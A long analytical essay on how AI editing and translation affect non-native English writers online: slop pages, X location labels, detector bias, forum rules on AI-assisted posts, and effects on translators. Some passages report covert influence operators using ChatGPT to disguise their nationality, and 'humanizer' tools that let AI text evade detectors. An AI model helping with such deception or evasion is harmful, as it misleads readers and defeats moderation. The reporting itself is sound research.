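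The higher share for English pages does not measure how much low-effort content comes from abroad, because the study does not record where authors live and counts edited text along with generated text. A Nepali hotel that has an LLM correct its English adds to the total just as a spam site does.

There is less evidence about ordinary posts. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that AI wrote about 2.5 percent of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. That figure is probably out of date because the tools have improved so much since then.

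### Americans in Lagos and Macedonia

In November 2025, X profiles began showing the country or region each account seemed to operate from. Many accounts that posed as American turned out to be based elsewhere. 404 Media's *America's Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle* lists "Ivanka News" in Nigeria, "MAGA Nadine" in Morocco and "Barron Trump News" in Macedonia. Most of the accounts that made headlines supported Donald Trump, but The Cipher Brief (2025) found an anti-Trump account that claimed to be in North Carolina but had connected through Nigeria's app store.

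The location data had errors, and people spread false claims about it. Axios (2025) reported that X soon withdrew information about where accounts had been created because it was unreliable for old accounts. The Department of Homeland Security denied a rumour that its account was based in Israel.

Journalists picked the most striking accounts. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic study of 8,200 accounts whose profiles claimed a US location and an interest in US politics. X's label confirmed the location for half of them and contradicted it for the other half.

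In the seven weeks before the labels appeared, the accounts with contradicted locations posted more about cryptocurrency and more material that looked like scams than the accounts that really were in the US, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also posted slightly more misleading content, but they were less toxic and leaned no further to the left or right.

After the labels appeared, accounts with contradicted locations posted 13 percent less than they would have had they followed the other accounts' trend. The drop was 29 percent for accounts in Africa and 24 percent in Asia, but close to zero in Europe. Readers' responses to each post did not measurably change, perhaps because few people open a profile before replying.

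Chuai and colleagues take the regional difference as a sign that the people behind the accounts in Africa and Asia were lying, since an American is more likely to have moved to Europe than to either continent. That is plausible, but fear of abuse could also explain the difference. Someone who has moved home from Texas to Lagos and not updated her profile has more reason to expect abuse than someone who has moved to London. The researchers also warn that travel, privacy software and mistakes by X can produce a mismatch.

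### Covert campaigns in borrowed English

Political operatives can use the same tools to hide their nationality. OpenAI bans accounts it catches doing this and publishes reports on them. These reports often grade a campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six.

In one case, operators probably based in China asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, to write short English comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The comments seem to have drawn little response from real users, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The same report puts a separate campaign criticising US tariffs, also probably run from China, in Category One, meaning it stayed on one platform and did not spread to real audiences.

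Russian operators promoting a supposed institute of experts told ChatGPT to remove any clue that they were Russian, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Their social media posts typically got few views, though some of their Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of Category Three on the six-category scale it uses to rate the impact of influence operations. An article on the institute's website, which OpenAI's models did not write, called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so the article was probably machine-translated.

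Good English seems to do little for a campaign without an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian content farm whose AI-generated posts, made in a single batch, got from almost no views to tens of thousands. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

The most successful campaign in these reports targeted Latin America, not English speakers. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest rating it had given to a campaign it disrupted (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. Local employees who did not know whom they were working for produced much of what the operators' fake research centre published (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian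 influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

OpenAI can describe only the campaigns it catches, and better-hidden ones may have reached more people. It also has little information about operators who run open models on their own computers, as one Chinese operation did.

### Does a foreign origin mean worse content?

None of these sources compares a typical producer in an English-speaking country with a typical one elsewhere. Chuai and colleagues come closest, but they selected foreign accounts that claimed to be in the US, which excluded foreigners who were honest about their location. Canada and Britain were also among the most common true locations, and the study did not measure who used AI. The investigations of Facebook pages have a similar limitation because reporters looked for foreign networks, and pages of AI-generated outrage run by Americans are less newsworthy.

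Counting posts can also give a misleading impression of people. Suppose 100,000 people in India post in English and 1,000 of them run slop pages, posting 50 times as often as everyone else. One percent of the people would then produce about a third of the posts:

(1,000 × 50) ÷ (1,000 × 50 + 99,000 × 1) ≈ 0.34

DiResta, in *On the Internet No One Knows You’re a “MAGA patriot” in Lagos*, argues that people make more of whatever earns them attention and money, wherever they live. The same incentive would apply to someone in Ohio. She gives the example of teenagers in Macedonia who got rich from junk content about American politics years before ChatGPT.

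Payouts therefore explain a good deal. 404 Media goes further and calls platforms' payment programmes "almost entirely to blame". The Sri Lankan network's success despite its bad English is some evidence for this view. Its pages misused the verb "to be" and invited people to "fallow" them, and its most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, showed a real rally. In 2024, 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* had already found that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for bizarre AI images, which need few words in any language.

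But "almost entirely" is too strong, because producers weigh payment against cost. If a post earns $2 and costs $5 to write and illustrate, nobody will make it for money. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, people will make thousands of such posts. The platform could stop them by cutting the payment to 5 cents, without any change in the tools. Cheaper tools and higher payouts each make the other more harmful, but the platform directly controls only the payouts.

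On 25 March 2026, X announced that it would give more weight to views from a creator's home region, which included neighbouring countries and people who spoke the same language. Musk paused the plan within hours, after creators outside the US objected, according to Net Influencer. If X had gone ahead, researchers could have checked whether foreign accounts posted less about American politics while still having the same AI tools.

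In September, X replaced its payment scheme with one that rewards original work. Applicants need 500 verified followers and 500,000 views from verified users within 90 days, according to Ammon News' *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026). Judging Sunita's work is fairer than judging her location, because the March plan could have paid her less for reaching the English-speaking pump owners who needed her advice. But the new thresholds are far beyond the reach of a repairer with a few dozen followers. Nobody has yet published figures on whether the scheme has reduced slop.

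### Honest newcomers under suspicion

Readers who learn that many "American" accounts are fake may start to distrust any account with a foreign label. In the invented example above, a reader who hid every post from India would avoid the third that are slop but also lose the other two thirds, including those by Sunita, who has never claimed to be American.

Research on Chinese platforms, which introduced location labels earlier, suggests this risk is real. Chuai and colleagues cite studies of Weibo in which labels reduced discussion between provinces and increased replies insulting people for where they came from. But experiments on three Chinese platforms found less bullying, so the effect may depend on how a platform displays the label. On X, replies pointing out a false location became more common but remained rare.

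Readers may also distrust a non-native speaker because of how she writes. ISD used recurring mistakes in English as one sign that the pages it studied belonged to a single foreign network, and OpenAI pointed to odd phrasing on a channel that posed as American. Both had plenty of other evidence, but someone reading a forum has only the post. That reader may mistake her for a scammer if she writes her own English, or for a bot if she has an LLM polish it.

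Detection software cannot reliably clear a writer suspected of using AI. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. According to Visokay and colleagues, the author denies using AI, and the question was still unsettled when they wrote. They warn against treating a detector's score as proof of who wrote something. Their own method can correct for false alarms across millions of pages, but it can't show whether a particular writer was falsely flagged.

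## Do readers accept English that an AI has written or corrected?

Readers tend to judge English more harshly when it sounds like AI, even if they can't be sure that AI wrote it. Some also take it as a sign that the author isn't a native speaker, so people who use AI to remove their grammatical mistakes may still reveal that they have trouble with English. Online communities have started writing rules about AI text, but they disagree about how much AI help second-language writers may use.

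### Essays that arouse suspicion

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. Applicants had to promise they had received no prohibited writing or translation help, which from 2023 included generative AI. GPTZero, a commercial detector, flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT. In the 2025 cycle, it classed at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 69 percent of international applicants and 39 percent of domestic ones.

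Essays improved after ChatGPT's release, especially those by international applicants, and mostly in grammar, style and clarity. But in 2023 and 2024, each essay flagged as AI-written was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission to the programme. After the researchers adjusted for hundreds of other differences between applicants, such as test scores and work experience, the gap shrank to 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for the typical AI user, who submitted two or three. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the gap grew to about 6 points, which suggests that better writing had partly offset the penalty.

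The programme did not run essays through a detector, so officers could penalise AI use only if they noticed it. Isley and colleagues tested whether they could by having five officers read up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written, and rate each essay's quality and how likely it was that AI had written it. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have picked out the AI one about 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent by guessing. They gave lower scores to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and actual AI use.

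About a third of the essays the officers suspected were human-written, according to GPTZero. If half of all the essays were AI-written, the officers must have suspected roughly 72 percent of the AI essays and 34 percent of the human ones. Readers with the same ability would do much worse on a forum where AI had written only one post in ten. The share of suspected posts that AI had really written would be:

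(0.1 × 0.72) ÷ (0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.34) ≈ 0.19

Four out of five suspicions would be wrong.

The admissions result may not carry over to forums, because officers who knew about the ban may have been punishing rule-breaking more than style. They may also have suspected some essays for lacking substance in ways that the researchers' quality scores missed. A cleaner experiment would show everyone the same post and tell some readers that the author wrote it in English, others that AI polished it and others that a tool translated it from Hindi. The comparison between translated and AI-generated text is the relevant one for Sunita, and readers might well forgive translation more readily.

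### Do detectors still flag second-language writers?

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent of the Chinese students' essays and 5 percent of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged the same fifth of the TOEFL essays.

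The researchers blamed perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ)^(−1/n)

P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities the model gives to successive tokens. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, and if every token had a probability of one in ten, it would be 10. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models usually generate likely words. Writing by people with a small English vocabulary also tends to have low perplexity.

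*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes another test from that study. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT rewrote them with word choices more like a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified them. A Chinese student in 2023 could therefore make an essay look more human to the detectors by having AI rewrite it.

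Detectors have improved since then. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (*Different Time, Different Language*, 2026) ran the same two sets of essays through Plagramme, a current commercial detector, which flagged 23 percent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is less than half the rate of the best detector in 2023, but Chinese students still wrote all the essays that were wrongly flagged. Perplexity had almost no relationship with Plagramme's scores, so it no longer explains the gap.

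The problem also depends on the language. Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector on Czech and found no consistent bias against learners. Learners' Czech was harder to predict than native speakers', probably because their many grammatical mistakes outweighed the effect of their limited vocabulary.

Short texts are riskier for non-native writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that after the 2023 study, the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers in its own tool's results only for texts under 300 words. This is a company's account of its own product, but it fits the admissions study, where the essays ran from 250 to 500 words and GPTZero falsely flagged international applicants no more often than others. The gap is a problem for short forum posts, such as Ravi's 47-word draft about the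 pump controller.

How often human writing is flagged as AI depends most on the choice of detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that second-language writers had sent to an editing company. About 105,000 of these dated from before ChatGPT, so people must have written them. One detector flagged almost none of them, and another flagged them all. The study used the same cut-off score for every detector, and a different cut-off could have made some of the worst ones more accurate. But a moderator who uses a free detector with its default settings could easily get results as bad as theirs.

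Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a human editor. After editing, some detectors gave fewer false alarms and others gave more. MAGE's rate fell from 17 to 8 percent, while Fast-DetectGPT's rose from 25 to 32 percent. The paper's tables give different sizes for these changes but the same direction. The writers and their ideas were the same in both versions, so the detectors were partly responding to style. The study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison, so it measures false alarms but doesn't show whether second-language writers get more of them.

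The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text written without AI, but they don't reliably distinguish text that AI has polished from text it has generated. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an LLM improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Two detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but GPTZero flagged 38 percent of the revised versions and Pangram 64 percent. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, GPTZero flagged 49 percent of the revised versions and Pangram 80 percent.

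The LLM had instructions to improve the prose and make at least some changes, so detectors might flag text less often after a strict grammar check. Even so, a detector could give Ravi's polished post the same label as one an LLM had written from scratch. Someone determined to cheat can often avoid that label by using a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to evade detectors. When Karr and colleagues put the AI text through one, more than 96 percent of it escaped detection.

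A detector can treat every text alike and still flag second-language writers more often, because they use AI to polish their writing more often. Suppose it never flags unassisted writing and flags half of all AI-polished posts. If 60 percent of second-language writers and 20 percent of native speakers polish their posts with AI, it will flag 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

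### ChatGPT's style as a foreign accent

Many second-language writers use AI to avoid sounding foreign, but for some scientists this has backfired. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) analysed 76,453 reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2018 to 2024. Reviewers could not see authors' names, yet papers with more authors in countries where English is less widely spoken got lower scores, less praise for clarity and more complaints about it. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for what else the reviewers had said.

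These gaps shrank a little after ChatGPT's release, but for most groups the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was authors in China, whose papers reviewers no longer rated lower than others. The statistics can't show whether ChatGPT was responsible, and they use the country of an author's institution, which is only a rough guide to the author's language.

Lepp and Smith also interviewed 14 people who had taken part in the conference, 13 of whom had a first language other than English. Several said that, as reviewers, they had once taken missing plurals and wrong tenses as signs of a non-native author, and had associated non-native authors with weaker research. Now they took flowery phrasing and words like "delve" as signs of ChatGPT, and associated ChatGPT with non-native authors. One reviewer explained that non-native speakers use it more and are less likely to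 notice when its phrasing is unusual in English papers. Another realised during the interview that she distrusted authors both for making mistakes and for using AI to remove them.

Fourteen volunteers can't show how common this reasoning is, and Lepp and Smith don't claim they can. But strikingly, most of the people who described it were second-language writers themselves. A Chinese reviewer said he graded papers more harshly when he thought the authors were in China, and avoided certain phrases in his own papers so that nobody would do the same to him.

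AI help has also replaced some human help. One interviewee recalled that senior students and a supervisor used to rewrite the interviewee's sentences, but now commented only on the larger points and left the grammar to the author. A colleague who fixes a sentence can ask what the writer meant, and the result doesn't sound like ChatGPT.

Sounding artificial can hurt even an established scholar. In *AI writing tools will not fix academia's language discrimination problem*, Natalia Kucirkova, a professor in Norway, recounts that a reviewer told her she "did not sound like a human".

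### A pull toward American writing

Readers learn to recognise AI-assisted English partly because the tools lead different people to use similar wording. Scientific abstracts have moved slightly closer to American ones since ChatGPT, but that evidence comes from comparing papers without knowing who used AI. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth asked a boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, were offered sentence completions as they typed by GPT-4o, an LLM that is now old.

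On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between the Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. AI also made the texts within each group more alike.

Agarwal and colleagues compared texts by Indians and Americans who wrote with AI to texts by those who wrote without it. AI moved Indian texts toward the Americans' unassisted writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts toward the Indians' by 0.12. The difference is modest. The researchers also compared each of a few hundred texts with many others, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the results are.

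AI affected more than the choice of subject, since it also made Indian and American leave requests, which mention no festivals or foods, harder to tell apart. Software trained to distinguish them correctly classified 83 percent of those written without AI and 60 percent of those written with it. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain this, because AI had no clear effect on the number of grammatical errors in the Indian texts.

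The AI's suggestions visibly changed some of what people wrote. Its first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the Indians writing without AI chose sushi, while three of those writing with it did. An Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who had AI suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, new clothes and gifts in a passage that could describe Christmas almost as well.

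Indians finished 35 percent faster with the suggestions, and Americans 30 percent faster. About half the text of the Indians' AI-assisted essays came from the model. People who start with a complete draft, as Ravi does, give the AI less room to supply the content than people who accept suggestions halfway through a sentence. The experiment is therefore better evidence about writing with AI from the start than about polishing or translation.

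### Hacker News asks for people's own words

Since March 2026, the *Guidelines* of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, have included the line "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments. HN is for conversation between humans." The rule also covers comments that AI has only polished, but the site has no equivalent rule for the articles that people link to.

Daniel Gackle, the site's moderator, who posts as dang, said in 2025 that the site had never allowed generated comments. He had been reluctant to add this to the guidelines, he explained, because the area was fuzzy and changing fast, and members were handling it fairly well.

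When the rule came in, Gackle presented it partly as a way to protect second-language writers. He had seen members attack people for AI-sounding comments, and wanted to help those "who don't realize how much damage they're doing to their reception here". He had already argued in a 2025 comment that the site would be better off with what these people originally wrote, and that non-native speakers "nearly always do just fine" in their own words. By July 2026, he was telling people who emailed him that mistakes were becoming a sign of authenticity.

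Ravi's draft illustrates the case for the rule. Its grammar is poor, but a pump owner can follow it, and it includes "maybe i am wrong", which is missing from the polished version. In a discussion with Gackle that July, a commenter who reviews many AI-written documents at work described a related problem. When he finds a mistake in one, he can't tell whether the author misunderstood something or missed an error by the AI, so he doesn't know what to discuss with the author. This is a serious problem on a forum, where discussion is the purpose.

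Gackle described the reaction to AI-sounding prose as a kind of allergy that puts a text in a "low-status bucket". His advice is sound if readers mind mistakes less than AI polish. He sees far more comments than most people, so his impression is some evidence, but he doesn't see the comments that people never posted because they were embarrassed by their English. Lepp and Smith also found reviewers who distrusted grammatical mistakes. Readers of a casual forum may well be more tolerant than scientific reviewers. A simple test would be to show some of them Ravi's draft and others the polished version.

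Members have raised several objections. In reply to Gackle, edanm argued that the line is hard to draw, since someone might ask an AI only for synonyms, and that editing is especially valuable to non-native speakers. BeetleB said that nobody notices good AI editing, so the comments that annoy people may be a small minority of the assisted ones. kelnos, a native English speaker, wants to read comments that came entirely from a human brain, but would make an exception for people who are unsure of their English and want to fix errors that could mislead readers.

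A second-language writer who posts as planb uses LLMs to look for wording but avoids copying it verbatim. To demonstrate, he posted ChatGPT's version of his own comment. Another user complained that ChatGPT had flattened the prose and slightly changed the meaning, for instance by turning "gladly" into "happy to". Such small changes seldom matter in a comment about writing tools but could matter a good deal in a fault report.

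If BeetleB is right that members can report only the AI editing they notice, the rule will fall hardest on people who can't tell when a phrase sounds like ChatGPT, who are mostly people with weaker English. A fluent writer can remove those phrases and keep using AI. Gackle's reason for the rule is to protect second-language writers from attack, but those who have never read the guidelines will now also be attacked for breaking a rule.

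### Rules that allow some help

In the same month, English Wikipedia adopted a different rule, which bars people from using LLMs to write articles but lets them use LLMs for copyediting, and for translation if they can check the result against the source. Ravi could have an LLM correct a paragraph he had written, provided he checked that the meaning hadn't changed. He could also use one to translate an article from Hindi.

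The two rules differ partly because the sites have different purposes. Hacker News readers come partly for the people who write there, while readers of an encyclopedia want accurate statements and rarely care about the author's voice. Polished prose therefore does less harm on Wikipedia, but an undetected error does more because it can stay in an article for years. Requiring someone to check the translation addresses that risk, though the trouble with OKA's paid translators showed that people who can check a text don't always do so.

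Moderators applying a rule that allows help with grammar see only the finished text. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, a second-language member drew on their experience of living across cultures to comment on why people idealise foreign ones. The member had an LLM review the grammar and phrasing, and moderators removed the comment as LLM-generated. In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, the member complained that moderators can leave up a native speaker's low-quality post because it sounds human but remove a non-native speaker's thoughtful one because its English is too clean.

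That is one side's account, and "grammar and phrasing" can include a lot of rewriting. But the moderators had no reliable way to tell how much the LLM had changed. A detector would have helped little, because even the best ones often flag polished text. If the member had posted the original draft alongside the polished version, moderators could have compared them.

### People who can't check the English

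Under Hacker News' rule, Ravi can still take part in the discussion, though his English will be less polished. The rule hurts Sunita much more, because she doesn't know enough English to explain the cold night and the old seal, and she can't post in Hindi because the site requires English.

The rule doesn't mention machine translation, which some members consider different from AI editing. The user girvo argued that translated text keeps more of the person in it than technical prose by an LLM. But Gackle wrote in July that the distinction was "unfortunately completely wrong", judging by what the moderators were seeing. Gackle's view is plausible now that LLMs do much of the translating, because the same model may use the same stock phrases whether it is translating or polishing. So members may mistake Sunita's own report for something a chatbot made up.

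One member answered that people have always learned English by making mistakes, and should keep doing so. Gackle disagreed, because he wants the most interesting site he can get, and waiting for people to learn English would keep interesting work off it. For example, a non-native speaker had got a large AI model running on a slow computer, and the moderators helped him present the work, which reached the top of the site. Gackle doubted that it would have got through without their help. He asked, without answering, whether people with valuable things to contribute but too little English should automatically be excluded.

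A moderator's help is probably the best solution for a post that a moderator happens to notice, but it takes a person's time, and Sunita would also need it for every reply.

Wikipedia has a better reason for excluding her. She can't tell whether an English article is accurate, and somebody who knows both languages can usually translate the same Hindi article. A report of her own repairs is different, because nobody else opened those controllers. If a forum rejects her translation, its members can't get the information from a more fluent source, but accepting it means risking that the tool has left out a "don't".

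Ravi could remove most of that risk by reading the English before she posts it. His check would satisfy a rule like Wikipedia's, but on Hacker News he would have to translate her report himself, in imperfect English. Either way, she can take part only because her brother knows English. A repairer without such help could check only the names of parts.

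## Who gains from the added voices, and who pays?

The people who gain the most have something specific to say and speak a language the tools handle well. Readers have more posts to sort through, and professional translators have lost work and income.

### When is a post worth writing?

In a simple economic model, a person posts when:

chance of being read × benefit of being read > cost of writing

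Suppose Sunita would give two hours of her time to have pump owners read her fault report properly (all the numbers here are invented). Writing it in English with a dictionary would take her three hours, and because her English is broken, there would be only a 10 percent chance that they read it properly. The expected benefit is worth 12 minutes of her time, but the writing would take 180, so she doesn't post. A translation tool cuts the work to 10 minutes and raises the chance to 30 percent. The expected benefit is then worth 36 minutes, which is more than the work takes, so she posts.

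AI also lowers the cost of producing junk posts. Once a junk post costs less than it is expected to earn, a page owner can publish thousands of them, while Sunita has only one fault to report. AI therefore tends to multiply worthless posts more than useful ones.

The extra posts can also drive Sunita away again. Her 10 minutes are worthwhile only if she has at least an 8 percent chance of being read. If crowding lowers that chance to 5 percent, she will stop posting, however good her translation tool is.

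For readers, suppose the forum's 200 members each spend three seconds deciding whether to read a new post, or 10 minutes between them. A useful post saves the members 100 minutes of wasted repair work in total. Then:

readers' gain = 100 × useful posts shown − 10 × all posts shown

The table gives the result, in minutes, when the tools bring 100 extra posts. The good filter hides 80 percent of the worthless posts and 10 percent of the useful ones. The suspicious filter hides just as many worthless posts but also 60 percent of the useful ones, because it treats new accounts and AI-sounding English as signs of a worthless post.

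| Useful posts among the extra 100 | No filter | Good filter | Suspicious filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1,000 | +1,460 | +560 |
| 5 | −500 | +215 | −10 |

Without a filter, readers gain only if more than 10 percent of the extra posts are useful. The good filter lowers that threshold to 2.4 percent and the suspicious one to 5.3 percent. The suspicious filter hides 12 of the 20 people with something useful to say, even when it leaves readers better off than before. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that reviewers will fall back on an author's reputation, which would act as the same kind of filter.

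*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a whole market. If AI content requires enough extra searching and attention, making it cheaper to produce lowers total welfare, even though prices fall. This result follows from the assumed burden on users, so someone would still have to measure whether a real market or forum has passed the threshold.

### More posts and more books

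People seem to write more when writing takes less effort. Scientists who adopted LLMs posted more preprints, for example, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) finds a similar link for social media posts, and also provides a rough test of whether AI raises the chance of being noticed. An author's AI-written posts were 2.9 percentage points more likely to get at least one comment than the same author's other posts. They were only 0.3 points more likely to get any response, a difference that could be chance. Authors may also use AI for the posts they care about most, so the extra comments may not be due to the tool.

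Books provide better evidence on what readers gain. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) starts from the same rule, that people create a book when they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. The number of new titles on Amazon each month nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025. A detector found AI text in almost no new books in 2022 and in more than 60 percent during 2025. Books with AI text had fewer readers and lower ratings, mostly because less experienced and less successful authors were more likely to use AI. But some found an audience, and Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 7 percent in 2025. A later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, calls the gain modest and gives no figure in its abstract.

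This estimate leaves out the effort of sorting through more books. In the kind of demand model the researchers used, an extra book can't make buyers worse off because ignoring it takes no effort, so the result could not have been negative.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect on other authors, using 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction released since January 2023. The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold by early 2026, while revenue grew only 9-fold. Some of that gap arose because the sample began with one quarter's new books and then accumulated older ones, which usually sell less. A fairer comparison covers only each book's first three months on sale, including pre-orders. By that measure, books without AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres.

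Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were publishing before LLMs still produce as many books without AI text as they did before, which can be true even if they earn less per book. Buyers filter fairly well. Books with substantial AI text made up 20 percent of Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample but only 10 percent of the top 5 percent by early sales. Neither study recorded authors' first languages, so we can't tell how many of the newcomers had been kept out by the need to write in English.

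More output can also increase variety. Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that AI images crowded out other images in an online marketplace, yet the quality and variety of what people sold both rose. In some areas of science, the extra output has been much more repetitive. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites research on papers that use one American health database to look for links between a single factor and a disease. Publication of these papers rose about 47-fold around the time LLMs became widely available, and hundreds of them tested pairs of variables that others had already tested. Reviewers can spend as long checking a repeated result as a new one.

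### What better translation did on eBay

The best-known causal estimate of the effect of lowering the language barrier comes from online shopping. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) studied eBay's 2014 switch from Microsoft's Bing Translator to its own system. For buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America, the new system began translating searches in May and item titles in July. A search for "ropa femenina" now returned results for "women's clothing" instead of "clothes female". According to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*, the share of translated titles that experts accepted rose from 82 to 90 percent.

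*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* compares the change in US sales to these countries with the change for countries that did not get the new system. This assumes that sales to the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had in the previous year. The working paper estimated an increase of 17.5 percent over six months. The published version's estimate is 10.9 percent, which should replace the earlier figure.

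Sales rose most where buyers had more to work out. The effect was larger for varied goods such as clothes and antiques than for standardised ones such as phones, and larger for listings with long titles. It was also larger for inexperienced buyers and for cheap items, where the effort of understanding a listing is greater relative to the price. Sunita's fault report resembles a long listing for an unusual item, so translation quality probably matters more for it than for a short comment.

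But the study measured English-speaking sellers reaching Spanish-speaking buyers. Applied to discussion, it shows that people respond to more English material when they can find and read it, but not that English speakers respond to foreigners. A purchase also needs much less language than a conversation, since a photo and a price tell the buyer part of what they need to know. Brynjolfsson himself warned against generalising too far, because eBay's customers did not have to change anything else for the translation to help. On a forum, other members still have to decide to answer.

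Later evidence on online trade is more limited. *Levelling the playing field*, from IREUS, a research institute at the National University of Singapore, describes a study by Cao and Li of online platforms where clients hire freelancers. Non-native English speakers gained after ChatGPT appeared, but the gap between them and native speakers was probably already closing, and Cao and Li say they may have overstated the effect. RePEc's *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* lists other studies that cite the eBay paper, including a randomised experiment with translated chatbots on a shopping platform. Commerce is much easier to study than discussion because every sale leaves a record of its value.

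### What translation and dubbing cost

Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* lists a charge to developers of $20 per million characters translated with its LLM, half for the input and half for the output. Sunita's 57-word report would cost less than a cent to translate at that rate, and for one post she could use a free app. *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026), a Boing Boing item that Hult sent to a language-policy mailing list, gives rates of 15 to 30 cents a word for human translation and 5 to 15 cents for post-editing. A human translator would therefore charge roughly $9 to $17 for Sunita's report.

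Dubbing prices have fallen in a similar way. Perso AI's *AI Dubbing Pricing 2026* compares three monthly plans that would cover 25 minutes of AI dubbing, at $6.99, $29 and $39. That is 28 cents to $1.56 a minute if the customer uses the whole allowance. Perso AI puts professional human dubbing at $20 to $50 or more a minute, but it sells AI dubbing and so has a reason to choose a high figure.

Dubbing a three-minute repair video costs about $1 to $5 with AI and $60 to $150 with people. If English-language views earned $2 per thousand (an invented rate), the AI dub would pay for itself after about 400 to 2,300 views and the human one after 30,000 to 75,000. A small channel could get enough views to cover the AI dub, but probably not the human one.

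There seem to be no published figures on how much creators who speak other languages have earned from English dubs. Book sales suggest that earnings from AI-assisted work can be very uneven. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, the top-earning author name with substantial AI text made $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon's commission, while many other AI-assisted books sold little.

### Translators and language learning

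Many translators now correct machine output, which is called post-editing, for much less than they used to earn. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026), Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said one large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly income. But careful post-editing can be slower than translating, because the translator has to check two texts at once. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, said it was two or three times harder and paid half as much.

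Experienced translators told the newspaper that they were refusing this work and that less skilled people were replacing them. Some companies are now dropping the human check. The share of US employees who are translators or interpreters has fallen almost 20 percent from its peak, and their typical pay is now below the national average. New translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. *AI and Freelancers* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2025) compared freelance markets before and after the launch and also found that ChatGPT displaced translators.

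The decline began before LLMs. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the US and found that translator employment did worse where people used Google Translate more, using each area's interest in the service as a proxy for use. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. Marques (2023), in *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, reports an OECD study that found no effect of AI on demand for language professionals between 2015 and 2019. The findings may differ because demand can hold steady overall even if it would have grown more without machine translation.

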